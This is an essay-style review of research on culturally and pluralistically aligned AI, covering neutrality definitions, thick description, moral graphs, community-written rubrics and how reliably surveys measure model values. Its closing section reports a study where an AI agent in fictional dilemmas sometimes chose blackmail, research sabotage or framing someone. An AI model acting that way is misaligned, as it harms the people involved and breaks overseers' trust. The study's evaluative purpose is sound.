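In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes that AI answers on controversial topics should aim for maximum equal approval. Researchers ask people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, then look for the answer with the highest equal approval across all sides. This differs from asking which answer people prefer, since someone who opposes care homes can still say that a reply describes their objection fairly. Stray rejects the simpler idea that a neutral AI should never change anyone's mind, because it would have to hide good arguments.

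Part of the definition needs tightening. Suppose 75 per cent of the family-care side and 80 per cent of the professional-care side consider one draft fair, and 70 per cent of each side consider a second draft fair. Stray asks for the same percentage on each side, which favours the second draft even though more people on both sides consider the first fair. The instruction to find the highest approval that all sides can reach favours the first draft, and is the more sensible rule. The result also depends on how researchers divide people into sides, as it does for Polis.

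Taboos are a harder problem for this method. If one group is offended that a chatbot even mentions institutions, any reply that discusses them may get little approval from that group. Leaving institutions out would please the group but fail a daughter who urgently needs a place for her mother. Stray accepts that the method won't always give an ideal result and presents it as a default for when more specific knowledge isn't available.

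### Recording that people did not agree

*The urban right to AI* (2026) recommends recording disagreement that persists after discussion as a finding rather than an error. In the study, 12 people rated 20 images of public space on four criteria, first alone and then in groups. Discussion increased agreement on all four, but people still agreed less about inclusivity than about beauty. The sample is too small to establish how common this pattern is, though it makes sense that a photograph shows a square's appearance more clearly than who feels welcome there.

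*Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (2026), a study of how people on decentralised social media judge uses of generative AI, concludes that deliberation need not produce one boundary for everyone. It suggests asking members which conditions matter to them and looking for where they agree and differ. Asking this about care homes might show that some opponents would accept a home close enough for daily visits, while others would refuse any home.

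The definition of success also has to change. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) observes that some AI tools try to moderate people's positions, while others, such as the Habermas Machine, look for statements that a group can endorse. It argues that neither goal meets the main challenges of radical moral disagreement. Talking to a chatbot may have helped the daughter and her brother if each can now explain what the other fears, even if a measure of agreement shows no improvement.

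None of these approaches settles a decision that binds everyone. Suppose the town can afford either a new care home or more help for families at home, and asks an AI system to recommend one. An Overton reply would explain the choice without making it. Residents can't each steer a shared budget, matching the distribution would turn the decision into a lottery, and a description that both sides consider fair would not decide how to spend the money. The council would need a decision rule with stated weights. *Memetic Capture* suggests that communities in conflict could have separate rules and the right to opt out, which might work for advice or for budgets that the town can divide. A care home can't be divided, so in that case the council could at least publish the losing side's reasons with the decision and say what would lead it to reconsider.

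## The difference between what a community prefers and what its practices mean

A council that publishes the losing side's reasons still has to understand them. Some residents might object that a care home would "put our parents out of the house". The council could record the objection, count the people who agree with it and give it any weight without knowing what leaving the house means in that town.

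### Winks, sheep and necklaces

*The Interpretation of Cultures*, by the anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1973), explains this kind of understanding with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly close their right eyelids. One has a twitch and the other is winking at a friend. A camera would record the same movement, but the winker is deliberately sending a message to one person, in a code they both know, without anyone else noticing. A third boy might parody the wink to amuse his friends, and practise the parody at home in front of a mirror, moving his eyelid in the same way each time.

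A thin description of these boys includes only the movement, while a thick description also includes the context and shared understandings that make it a wink, a parody or a rehearsal.

Geertz adds a real case from Morocco in 1912. Robbers from a tribe that was resisting French rule killed two visitors of a Jewish trader named Cohen and stole his goods. Under a traditional trade pact, Cohen could claim several times the value of his losses. He went with a local sheikh and some armed men and seized the tribe's sheep. The tribe rode out to fight, saw who had taken the flock, and negotiated instead, agreeing to damages of 500 sheep. The French had banned such pacts, and when Cohen came back with his sheep, they accused him of spying for the rebels, imprisoned him and took the animals. An accurate record of who took whose sheep wouldn't show that the first seizure opened a legal claim and the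 last one asserted French authority.

Geertz concludes that "culture is public because meaning is". A wink works only because other people know the code. He rejects the view that a culture consists of rules, an "ethnographic algorithm", that an outsider could follow to behave acceptably. He points out that a Beethoven quartet is neither its score nor the skill needed to play it. On this view, a chatbot could follow every local rule about elder care and still misjudge what a family was doing by breaking one.

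An older example comes from the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, where the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski did fieldwork from 1915 to 1918. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak et al., 2025) recounts how islanders crossed dangerous waters in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands of no obvious practical use. In this exchange, known as the Kula, the ornaments symbolised achievement and social standing. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) adds that myths about ancient trading voyages turned these exchange relationships into inherited duties.

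Someone who relied on a ledger of the exchanges would infer only that the islanders liked jewellery very much, and might offer to deliver cheap armbands to every house. That would remove the voyage, the exchange partner and the prestige.

### The argument in steps

These examples support an argument against treating preferences as a full record of what a community cares about:

1. A preference records which option a person chose from those on offer.
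2. What an option means depends on the practices around it, as a wink depends on a code.
3. Two people can therefore make the same recorded choice while accepting or rejecting different things.
4. A model that fits the record has no basis for telling those people apart, so it may advise one of them badly when a new option comes up.

In each of two hypothetical towns, 90 per cent of people would rather keep a frail mother at home than move her to a care home. In the hill town, people see the move as a sign that her children have given up responsibility for her. In the harbour town, an older woman receives guests and settles family quarrels in her own house, a role she would lose by moving out. The table shows what three arrangements would mean in each town.

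| Arrangement | Hill town | Harbour town |
|---|---|---|
| Care home | Her children have given her up | She has lost her role |
| Her daughter's flat | Her children have taken her in | She has lost her role |
| Paid carer in her own house | Her children have left her to a stranger | She keeps her role |

A survey about only the first arrangement would find no difference between the towns. A model trained on its results might suggest the daughter's flat to everyone, which would suit the hill town and upset the harbour town. Suggesting a paid carer to everyone would have the opposite effect. The towns are invented, but Yao and colleagues' pairs of similar answers based on different values show that such coincidences occur.

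A defender of preferences could reply that the survey was too short, and that two more questions, about the flat and the paid carer, would have distinguished the towns without anyone interpreting anything. This reply is largely right. The argument shows that any particular record of preferences may be too narrow, but it doesn't show that every possible set of preferences would miss the difference.

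It is hard to know what to ask. A researcher who understood the harbour town would think of the flat at once, while one who didn't might ask 50 questions about the price and quality of care homes. New options also keep appearing, and a model has to infer how people would view them. It can do so better from the fact that a woman's role depends on her house than from a list of her neighbours' past choices.

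Knowing what an act means doesn't settle what someone should do. Geertz points out that everyone in the Moroccan story could have acted differently. Cohen could have dropped his claim, for example, and the robbers' tribe could have fought. Likewise, a daughter in the hill town may know exactly what her neighbours will think of a care home and choose one anyway. A thick description would help a chatbot explain the likely consequences of her choice, but not make it for her.

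Geertz also doubts that interpretation can predict behaviour. He compares interpretation to medical diagnosis and wants anthropologists to generalise within cases instead of across them. This is awkward for a developer, because most of the cases a model handles will be ones that nobody has described. But he does expect the ideas behind an interpretation to remain useful for explaining new events. If an account of the harbour town explained why people refuse care homes but not why they refuse their daughters' flats, the researcher would have to revise it.

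### Whether meaning can be an input

Some anthropological criticism suggests that meaning can't be an input. Geertz lists "turning it into traits and counting it" among the ways people avoid interpreting a culture. Schmer-Galunder questions whether values are suitable targets for optimisation, even when they are precisely defined. She compares AI development to scientific forestry in eighteenth-century Germany, where foresters planted timber trees at regular intervals and cleared the undergrowth. Timber production rose at first, but over several generations the soil deteriorated and the forests began to die.

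The comparison is a good warning about optimising one measure, but it doesn't show that a model can't use an account of what a practice means. Geertz thinks people can write interpretations down, consult them later and judge whether one is better than another. A developer could give a model a written interpretation of the harbour town's practices, as an instruction or as training material. The text would be no substitute for living there, but a chatbot doesn't need to become a resident, just as Geertz aimed to converse with Moroccans without becoming one. A chatbot that asked the daughter "Could your mother still have her friends round?" would already be a great help.

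Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, take a position in between. They want models to produce "thick outputs", meaning replies with layers of cultural meaning beyond surface correctness. They set three conditions for cultural alignment:

- The model has an adequate representation of a limited cultural context.
- It can produce thick outputs.
- Its reply reflects the context and intention of the user's message.

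Orlowski and colleagues conclude that cultural alignment exists only in individual interactions, because users are the ones who find a reply culturally meaningful. In *Taming Cultural Fractals*, a shorter essay, they give Vietnamese family dynamics as an example of a suitably limited context. They also recommend training raters to recognise and reward culturally grounded replies.

Their third condition is a problem for anyone who wants to set a cultural default. If a daughter mentions neither her country nor her family, the model has almost nothing to connect its reply to. It should probably ask her about her situation. And if developers train raters to reward grounded replies, someone first has to decide which replies are grounded.

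### "Meaning Is Not A Metric"

Kommers and colleagues accept that numbers lose meaning, but they attribute this to the format. They take the term "legibility" from the political scientist James C. Scott, who argued that a state can act only on information it can process. Institutions standardise people's lives into numbers because nobody could read millions of individual accounts. A music service can count how often someone plays a song, but the count doesn't show whether they like its beat or its lyrics. Language models can process words at that scale, so Kommers and colleagues propose using them with human experts to write and interpret thick descriptions.

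They identify five challenges, which the care-home case can illustrate:

- **Meaning exists only in context.** Knowing a mother's country and language doesn't reveal what her house means to the family.
- **There is no single source of truth.** She may see a move as exile while her son sees it as a rescue, and a system should keep both interpretations.
- **Lived experience and critical distance both matter.** A daughter talks about being there for her mum, while a sociologist talks about unpaid care. A good account needs both.
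- **What something means is different from how much it means.** Two women may rate Sunday lunch with their mothers 9 out of 10 for meaningfulness, one because it is a religious duty and the other because it keeps the family together.
- **People make meaning and keep changing it.** A day centre that once seemed shameful may become ordinary, and a chatbot's advice could contribute to the change.

The most concrete suggestion from Kommers and colleagues builds on qualitative coding, a standard method in the social sciences. A researcher writes a detailed definition of something to look for in texts, then scores each text for it. For example, someone studying distress on social media might describe how people use punctuation when enraged, and score each post from 0 (not present) to 3 (highly present). Experts currently write a new definition for each study. Under the proposal, a language model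 would write a definition for each situation and apply it, while professional coders check some of the same material.

The process Kommers and colleagues propose still ends in a score, so it breaks with metrics less than their title suggests. The advantage is that the score comes with a definition written for the situation, which people can read and dispute. Kommers and colleagues also accept that thickness is a matter of degree and that numbers can retain some context. Their paper is a position paper, with no experiment to show how well models would write these definitions.

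Kommers and colleagues take several objections to their project seriously. It might fail by producing a narrow measure that people mistake for what really matters, as happened with engagement on social media. It might also succeed, and give governments a powerful way to examine what citizens believe. A third objection is that the problem is political, since powerful institutions probably wouldn't use the technology well. Kommers and colleagues reply that political solutions need the technology to exist first. That reply is less convincing because the same technology would also serve the governments they worry about.

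### Who interprets

Anyone who collects thick descriptions has to decide who will interpret them. Schmer-Galunder writes that anthropology developed its most influential concepts largely in the service of colonial administration and imposed categories on people who had no part in creating them. She thinks AI researchers are now making similar mistakes and wants affected communities to have authority over interpretation.

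Geertz admits that an anthropologist's account is at best an interpretation of other people's interpretations. His Moroccan story, for example, apparently came from Cohen himself, 56 years after the events, so readers learn about the French officers and the robbers from a man who had suffered losses because of both. Similarly, if a developer asked only the eldest sons of the hill town what care homes mean, they might give a detailed and sincere account that leaves out the daughters who do most of the caring.

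A community may also have no single interpretation to record. Geertz compares studying a culture to reading a faded manuscript full of gaps, which could suggest that there is one text to recover. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in Pakistan where participants discussed AI-generated images of women in traditional clothes. One participant said the images should represent the culture instead of a small minority of women. Another replied that at least one image in four could show a woman from "a modern society". Although they agreed about what the clothes looked like, they disagreed about who should represent Pakistan. A single thick description would have to favour one of these views, so researchers would do better to keep several descriptions and record whose view each one reflects.

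Accounts written by a language model may also repeat stereotypes. Kommers and colleagues raise this risk by drawing on Donna Haraway's argument that all knowledge comes from a particular position. By her reasoning, a model could impose one outlook on many cultures while appearing neutral. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) found a clear example when they asked GPT-4o what an appropriate picture of a braille notetaker should show. Blind people use this device to read and write by touch, but the model's criteria included a display for visual feedback.

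Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but their mistakes may be harder to notice because models write fluently about almost anything. Geertz warns against trusting an interpretation just because it is coherent, since nothing is as coherent as "a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story". People who know the practice would still have to check a model's account of it against what happens.

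### The moral graph

Some researchers have designed formats that keep people's reasons and the situations in which they apply. One is the moral graph, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) developed in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They object that many statements that do well in Polis votes, such as "The AI should be fun", aren't values.

A value, in a definition taken from the philosopher Charles Taylor, is a criterion that people use in making choices and that matters to them for more than practical reasons. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open, which is only a practical criterion, and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, which reflects a value.

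A "values card" lists what a person pays attention to when making a choice based on a value. "Honesty" can produce several cards. One is about matching claims to the evidence, another about how a listener might misunderstand, and a third about speaking from the heart even when it feels risky.

In a trial, 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, each chose one of three requests to a chatbot. The requests came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and someone asking about the weapons used in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The process had three stages:

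1. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asked participants what an AI should consider in its response. If someone gave a slogan, it asked about a choice they had made themselves or a person they admired. It then drafted a values card, which the participant could edit.
2. GPT-4 wrote stories in which a character moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants read three stories and judged whether each character had become wiser. "Wiser" meant that the new value clarified what mattered about the old one or balanced it with other concerns.
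3. When a majority agreed, the researchers added an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with the kind of situation it applied to.

The median participant took 15 minutes, and the finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, which gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a highly ranked value. For example, people might judge "let her keep her role" wiser than "keep her company", and "keep her company" wiser than "keep her safe". The second judgement then also helps "let her keep her role" rank higher, even if nobody compared it directly with "keep her safe".

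Ranking values with PageRank can give more influence to people with relevant experience without anyone appointing experts. The researchers identified 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in those conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. The result is promising, but it concerns only one value in one scenario.

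Participants liked the process. Ninety-seven per cent produced a values card, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their value ended up in a fair position. The process also scored higher on questions about legitimacy than two Polis exercises with similar samples. These answers show how people felt about taking part, not whether the graph would improve a chatbot's advice.

One reason to be cautious about the graph itself is that the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may reflect how well it wrote the stories. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias from the model. They could measure it by showing other participants a story in which the character's values change in the opposite direction.

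Participants endorsed 38.2 per cent of the values cards they saw from their own scenario and 38.3 per cent of those from other scenarios. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that values carry over to new situations. But it could also mean that many cards are too general, since a card about helping someone think clearly would apply to a question about abortion, homework or nearly anything else.

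Interviews like these could distinguish the two imaginary towns. A daughter in the harbour town might say she considers whether her mother can still receive visitors, and one in the hill town might say she considers whether the family remains responsible. The interviewer wouldn't have to think of the daughter's flat in advance. However, each card records only what one person pays attention to. Because meaning is public, as Geertz argues, a researcher would also need to find out how relatives and neighbours would understand the move, which the daughter may misjudge.

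Klingefjord and colleagues left out about 4 per cent of cases because they could not reconcile two values. They accept that disputes about power may have no balancing value, and suggest voting or separate models for these disputes. They had not yet tested the method outside the United States or finished training a model on a moral graph.

### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to institutions. In a workshop presentation of the same project, Lowe and colleagues warn that an AI system can follow its users' intentions perfectly and still cause harm if the institutions around it have the wrong aims. The project proposes "thick models of value", structured accounts of what people care about that both AI systems and institutions could use.

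According to the summary of *EP 325 Joe Edelman on Full-Stack AI Alignment*, Rutt's interview with Edelman covered the limits of markets and voting, which rely on preferences, and criticisms of text-based approaches. The criticisms of text-based approaches are a useful correction to Kommers and colleagues, since replacing numbers with words achieves little if the words are as ambiguous as "honesty". Edelman's alternative is again to describe values by what people pay attention to when they choose.

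*Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, an announcement from the Meaning Alignment Institute, which created the moral graph, describes AI representatives that negotiate for citizens using a structured understanding of their core values. A representative that knew why a woman wanted to stay in her house could respond sensibly to a proposal that no survey had covered. But it could also misinterpret her on many issues at once, and she might not notice unless she could read and correct its account of her values. The announcement sets out a research programme and has no results from real institutions yet.

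### Thick evaluations

Qadri and colleagues preserved people's interpretations by making discussion part of the evaluation. They recruited 37 people through local partners: 11 in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. Participants first wrote requests for images of their own cultures, such as Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore, and commented on the results individually. They then discussed the images in workshops of about four hours. The researchers identified five kinds of judgement.

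| Dimension | What participants judged | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Whether a particular object looked right | Models couldn't draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower correctly |
| Missingness | Whether the images lacked expected features | No beaches, post offices or railway stations in images of Sri Lanka |
| Specificity | Whether details suited the particular region or subculture | Saris that resembled those of another region |
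| Coherence | Whether people, objects and behaviour belonged together | People boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship |
| Connotation | What the image suggested about the people in it | Beards on all the Pakistani men |

Someone could check an image of the Lotus Tower against a photograph, but the other judgements increasingly depend on knowing how people live. Beards are common in Pakistan, so showing any one man with a beard was not a mistake. The participants objected to what all the beards together implied about Pakistanis.

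The same detail can mean different things in different communities. A woman from Kashmir said that including women in hijabs might count as diversity in a Western country, but Muslims are the majority where she lives. To her, diversity would mean also seeing Muslim women without hijabs and women who aren't Muslim. A developer who measured diversity by counting hijabs could improve the score while showing her less of the variety she wanted.

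These workshops revealed distinctions that a single rating would hide, but participants couldn't put some of what they knew into words, even in a long conversation. When the researchers asked why an image was wrong, several people could only say that there was "a vibe" or "an energy". Qadri and colleagues also chose participants for their varied backgrounds and did not try to represent whole populations, so their results can't show how many Pakistanis share a particular objection.

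### Rubrics written with communities

A developer who wants to check thousands of outputs needs a quicker method than a four-hour workshop, such as a rubric, which is a list of written criteria for judging a piece of work. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) explains how rubrics can also serve as a reward in training, and notes that ambiguous wording affects the result.

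Johnson and colleagues wrote rubrics with 27 people: ten blind or partially sighted people in the United Kingdom, nine from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, both states in southern India. In online workshops of about an hour, participants judged pictures of objects important to their communities and explained their decisions. The researchers turned the most widely shared points into yes-or-no criteria. An image had to meet every criterion to count as appropriate.

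The criteria for the guide cane included white sections and a tip at the bottom, and excluded wooden walking sticks and candy-cane stripes. The researchers grouped these criteria under participants' reasons: a blind person must be able to use the cane, and nobody should mistake it for an object mainly used by sighted people. Unlike a checklist, a rubric that includes these reasons could help someone judge a new design that the criteria don't cover.

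Participants also had preferences that no factual description would reveal. Braille notetakers commonly have either an ordinary keyboard or a braille one, but participants preferred pictures with braille keyboards, which emphasised the role of touch in their culture and fitted their campaigns for investment in accessible technology.

When a researcher applied the rubrics by hand, the result matched the majority of participants for more than 80 per cent of the workshop images. Johnson and colleagues point out that this isn't an independent test, because they had used the same judgements to write the rubrics. Participants disagreed among themselves about 33 per cent of the images.

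The researchers then made 50 new images of each object with five image generators and compared their own judgements with those of GPT-4o, which applied the same rubrics. They report agreement of 78 to 88 per cent. But because most images failed, a judge that rejected everything would also have scored well, as the last column shows.

| Object | Appropriate according to researchers (%) | Agreement with GPT-4o (%) | Agreement if a judge rejected every image (%) |
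|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40 | 84 | 60 |
| Braille notetaker | 8 | 82 | 92 |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18 | 78 | 82 |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10 | 84 | 90 |
| Kasavu saree | 12 | 88 | 88 |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0 | 83 | 100 |

GPT-4o beat the simple strategy of rejecting every image only for the guide cane. It did recognise most of the appropriate images of four objects, which that strategy would miss, but only 22 per cent of the appropriate images of board games. It agreed with the researchers 98 per cent of the time about whether a cane was white, but only 39 per cent about whether braille cells had a valid arrangement. Many of the criteria it handled badly were ones that participants considered very important. Johnson and colleagues measured agreement and did not train an image generator on the rubrics, so their results don't show whether the rubrics would lead to better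 pictures.

Other studies have found similar problems with text. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), members of five African communities judged AI-generated stories. Including many recognisable names, foods and places wasn't enough to make a story fit a culture, because these also had to suit the context. AI judges matched some communities' judgements better than others'. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) used rubrics written by experts and found that AI judges systematically disagreed with the experts on implicit cultural criteria. The rubrics required a judge to rely only on the written criterion and the model's reply, so a judge couldn't use knowledge that people describe as "a vibe" unless someone had first put it into words.

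Rubrics also leave out disagreement. Some blind participants accepted a cane with red reflective tape and others didn't, so Johnson and colleagues left the tape out of the rubric. They warn that dropping contested points can favour a community's dominant views. A rubric for the hill town might contain "the family stays responsible", which everyone accepts, but nothing about whether daughters should bear that responsibility.

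Johnson and colleagues don't think their method could cover the thousands of communities that use a general-purpose model. They suggest asking community members to check a rubric written by a model, and holding workshops only where the rubric is badly wrong. This approach would have saved time on the Kasavu saree, for which GPT-4o's criteria largely matched the community's. But people notice errors on a list more easily than omissions. A harbour-town resident might approve 20 sensible criteria for advice about care without noticing that none mentioned the mother's house.

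## Testing whether a model has taken up the values

A town could write an excellent rubric or constitution and still get a chatbot that does not follow it. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect Anthropic's constitution, and they promise to be open about the differences. Anyone who persuades a developer to change a rule therefore needs to test whether the chatbot's advice has changed.

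The easiest test is to give the model a values survey and compare its answers with the community's. Researchers have found several ways this comparison can go wrong.

### Three assumptions behind surveying a model

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions that survey-based studies of models often make. The first, stability, is that a model's answers don't depend on trivial details of the test. The second is that a model that matches a culture on some issues will match it on others. The third, steerability, is that a prompt can reliably make a model answer like people from a particular culture. The researchers used five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

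One test of stability used 180 questions that pollsters had asked in 15 countries. Models saw the answer options in their original or reversed order, and had to give either an option's number or its full text. Across the countries, people's answers had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that, so a developer could mistake the effect of option order for a cultural difference.

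The researchers also looked for values in a practical task. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters into pairs expressing opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models rated 600 pairs. Asking the models for reasons before they rated the letters had an effect of 0.77 on preferences between long-term and short-term letters, but only 0.015 on preferences about power distance. A developer would therefore have to check stability separately for each value.

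Telling the model to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also changed some ratings. Khan and colleagues treat these roles as trivial variations, but the hiring manager worked for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", which could be a good reason to prefer long-term thinking.

One test of whether a match on some issues predicts a match on others had the models answer Hofstede's survey as people from 65 countries. A program grouped the countries using all six of Hofstede's current dimensions, then regrouped them using every smaller set. Groupings based on few dimensions agreed with the six-dimension grouping little better than chance. Agreement rose above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, only with many more dimensions.

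Real people's answers showed the same pattern, so the result is better evidence about Hofstede's dimensions than about the models. Even so, a developer can't assume that a model that matches Croatians on individualism will also match their views on care homes.

To test steerability, the researchers told models to answer as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. On average, a model's answers were 6.14 times as far from a country's real answers as two countries' answers were from each other. Software that optimised the prompt, using half of the questions and their real answers, reduced the ratio to 1.94. Even then, another country's answers were closer on average to a country's real answers than the model's were.

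Part of this gap probably comes from comparing a single choice with a national average. If a country averages 0.5 on a question whose four options are scored 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, the closest option is 0.17 away. Daryani and colleagues avoided this problem by asking newer models for percentages, and naming the country helped considerably. Steering by country name therefore works better now than the ratio of 6.14 suggests.

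Adding one answer option can also reverse a finding. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had earlier made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued those lives unequally. Khan and colleagues ran a similar comparison for 11 countries. When every option favoured one country or the other, GPT-4o preferred some countries to others. When they added "no preference", it chose that every time.

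Khan and colleagues conclude that forcing a choice produced the favourites. That is plausible, but GPT-4o may also have learned that neutrality is the acceptable answer to such questions. Similarly, a chatbot could state no preference between care homes and family care, yet mention care homes first in every reply.

### Measuring noise

For *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, researchers put the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map to twelve models, and compared the results with the positions of 88 countries. They repeated each question ten times with the same prompt, to measure how much a model's answers vary by chance. They also introduced each question in 30 different ways. They then calculated a ratio for each model and question:

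noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across wordings) / spread between models

Each spread is a standard deviation. Yi-6B, a small Chinese model, rated the importance of God from 1 to 10. Its answers had a spread of 1.48 across repeats and 0.99 across wordings, while the twelve models' average answers had a spread of 1.90:

(1.48 + 0.99) / 1.90 = 1.30

A ratio above 1 means that the noise in a model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs (42 per cent). The researchers excluded three more pairs because the model too often refused to answer.

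Adding the two spreads tends to overstate the noise. If the two sources of variation are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of the squared spreads. That gives Yi-6B a combined spread of 1.78 and a ratio of 0.94, so the model would pass.

The word "signal" is also misleading, because the ratio's denominator measures how much the twelve models differ from one another, not how much countries differ. If the spread between models halved to 0.95, Yi-6B's ratio would double to 2.60, even if its own answers were as steady as before. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time would score a perfect 0. The researchers accept that the ratio tests only whether answers are reliable, not whether they reflect culture.

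The change in map position is easier to interpret. The researchers compared a neutral introduction with a friendly one ("We'd love to hear your genuine perspective") and a blunt one. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, which is comparable to the distances between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11.

Nine of the twelve models are small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current models. But a larger model was not always steadier, since GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions and GPT-4o-mini's on only two.

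Refusals can also prevent measurement. Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate abortion or homosexuality under any of the 30 introductions, so the researchers couldn't place it on the map. Developers often train models to avoid giving opinions on contested subjects, which are also the subjects that best distinguish cultures in these surveys.

### A good match can be an accident

A model can also give steady answers that match a country for the wrong reason. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) had ten models, all now old, answer Hofstede's survey as an average person from each of 20 countries. The answers for all the countries bunched around a moderate average. India seemed to be the best match only because Indians' real scores are close to the global average.

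The researchers corrected for this by dividing a country's distance from the global average by the models' distance from that country. Giving the global average for every country would score 1. The models scored 1.99 for the United States and between 1.02 and 1.13 for Germany, Japan, India and Spain. They scored below 1 for the other 15 countries, where the global average would have been more accurate.

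A developer can use the same kind of baseline for advice. If a model trained on Croatian values suits Croatians no better than a model that gives everyone the same middle-of-the-road reply, the training has not helped them.

### What a "neutral" label measured

Tests based on concrete situations seem more useful than questions about God or national pride, but their labels can also mislead. NormAd is a set of 2,615 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. A model reads a story and judges whether the behaviour is acceptable, answering yes, no or neither. Along with the story, it sees a specific social rule in one version, a country and a general value in another, and only a country's name in the third.

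*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines the 797 NormAd stories whose correct answer is "neither". NormAd pairs each of these stories with a rule from a different cultural region, so "neither" means that the rule doesn't apply. For example, it pairs a story about greeting a host and thanking her before leaving with a rule about dressing neatly. A model given the rule can identify it as irrelevant, but a model given only the story and the word "Peru" has no basis for answering "neither".

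The researchers gave seven models the original test. They then asked separately whether the rule applied and whether the behaviour was acceptable. In the last two columns of the table, a score of 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the model sees | Correct overall (%) | "Neither" stories correct (%) | Does the rule apply? | Is the behaviour acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 78.4 | 47.0 | 0.629 | 0.876 |
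| Country and general value | 61.2 | 14.1 | 0.237 | 0.679 |
| Country only | 54.6 | 4.8 | 0.045 | 0.534 |

Overall scores can understate how much models know about etiquette in particular countries. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65 per cent when it was given only the country, but it judged about 94 per cent of the yes-or-no stories correctly. It lost nearly all its remaining marks on questions that nobody could have answered from the prompt.

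Asking the two questions separately worked well for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. The five small models tended to confuse them, and were more likely to answer that a rule didn't apply when the behaviour was unacceptable than when it was acceptable, by 60 percentage points for one model. Singh and colleagues recommend reporting the two results separately, along with how much the model confuses the questions.

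A test about care homes would need the same caution. A "neutral" label for a Croatian family in its answer key could mean that Croatians disagree, that they have no relevant norm, or that both choices are acceptable. Each of these meanings would call for different advice.

### Whether models follow particular principles

With a written constitution, researchers can test a model more directly by checking its replies against each principle. Huang and colleagues lacked such a measure for the public's constitution. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built one in *C3AI* and tried it on a small Llama model they had trained with 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution. The trained model and the original each answered 300 requests from a dataset about avoiding harmful replies. Another small Llama model then judged which of the two replies better followed each principle. A score of 50 per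 cent means training made no difference.

| Principle | Trained model preferred (%) |
|---|---|
| Avoiding aggression | 62.7 |
| Caution about medical advice | 62.0 |
| Cultural sensitivity (four principles) | 55.7 to 58.0 |
| Respect for human rights | 34.3 |
| Universal equality | 28.7 |
| Ethical sensitivity | 23.3 |
| Average of all 58 principles | 45.5 |

By this measure, the trained model followed its own constitution slightly less well than the original model did. But the judge had to choose a winner even when a principle was irrelevant to the request. The scores may therefore mix whether the principle applies with whether the reply follows it, as NormAd's do. The judge was also a small model, and Kyrychenko and colleagues accept that a different one might give different results.

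They conclude that models follow prohibitions better than positive, abstract principles. The top of their ranking mostly fits this, although the lowest-scoring principle is also worded negatively. People's preferences, however, favoured positive wording. The odds that the judge chose the same reply as people did were 27 per cent higher when it applied a positively worded principle than when it applied a negatively worded one. A community could therefore approve a positive principle that has little effect on the model, and would find this out only by testing it.

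The results on cultural sensitivity are mildly encouraging, but a chatbot can avoid offending anyone by saying very little, which wouldn't help a daughter who has to find care for her mother by Friday.

### When training carries over to new situations

No developer can train a model on every family's circumstances, so a value is useful only if the model applies it to cases it hasn't seen. Anthropic has studied this with a value much less contested than filial duty. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

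Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22 per cent of cases. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an assistant behaved well, which lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

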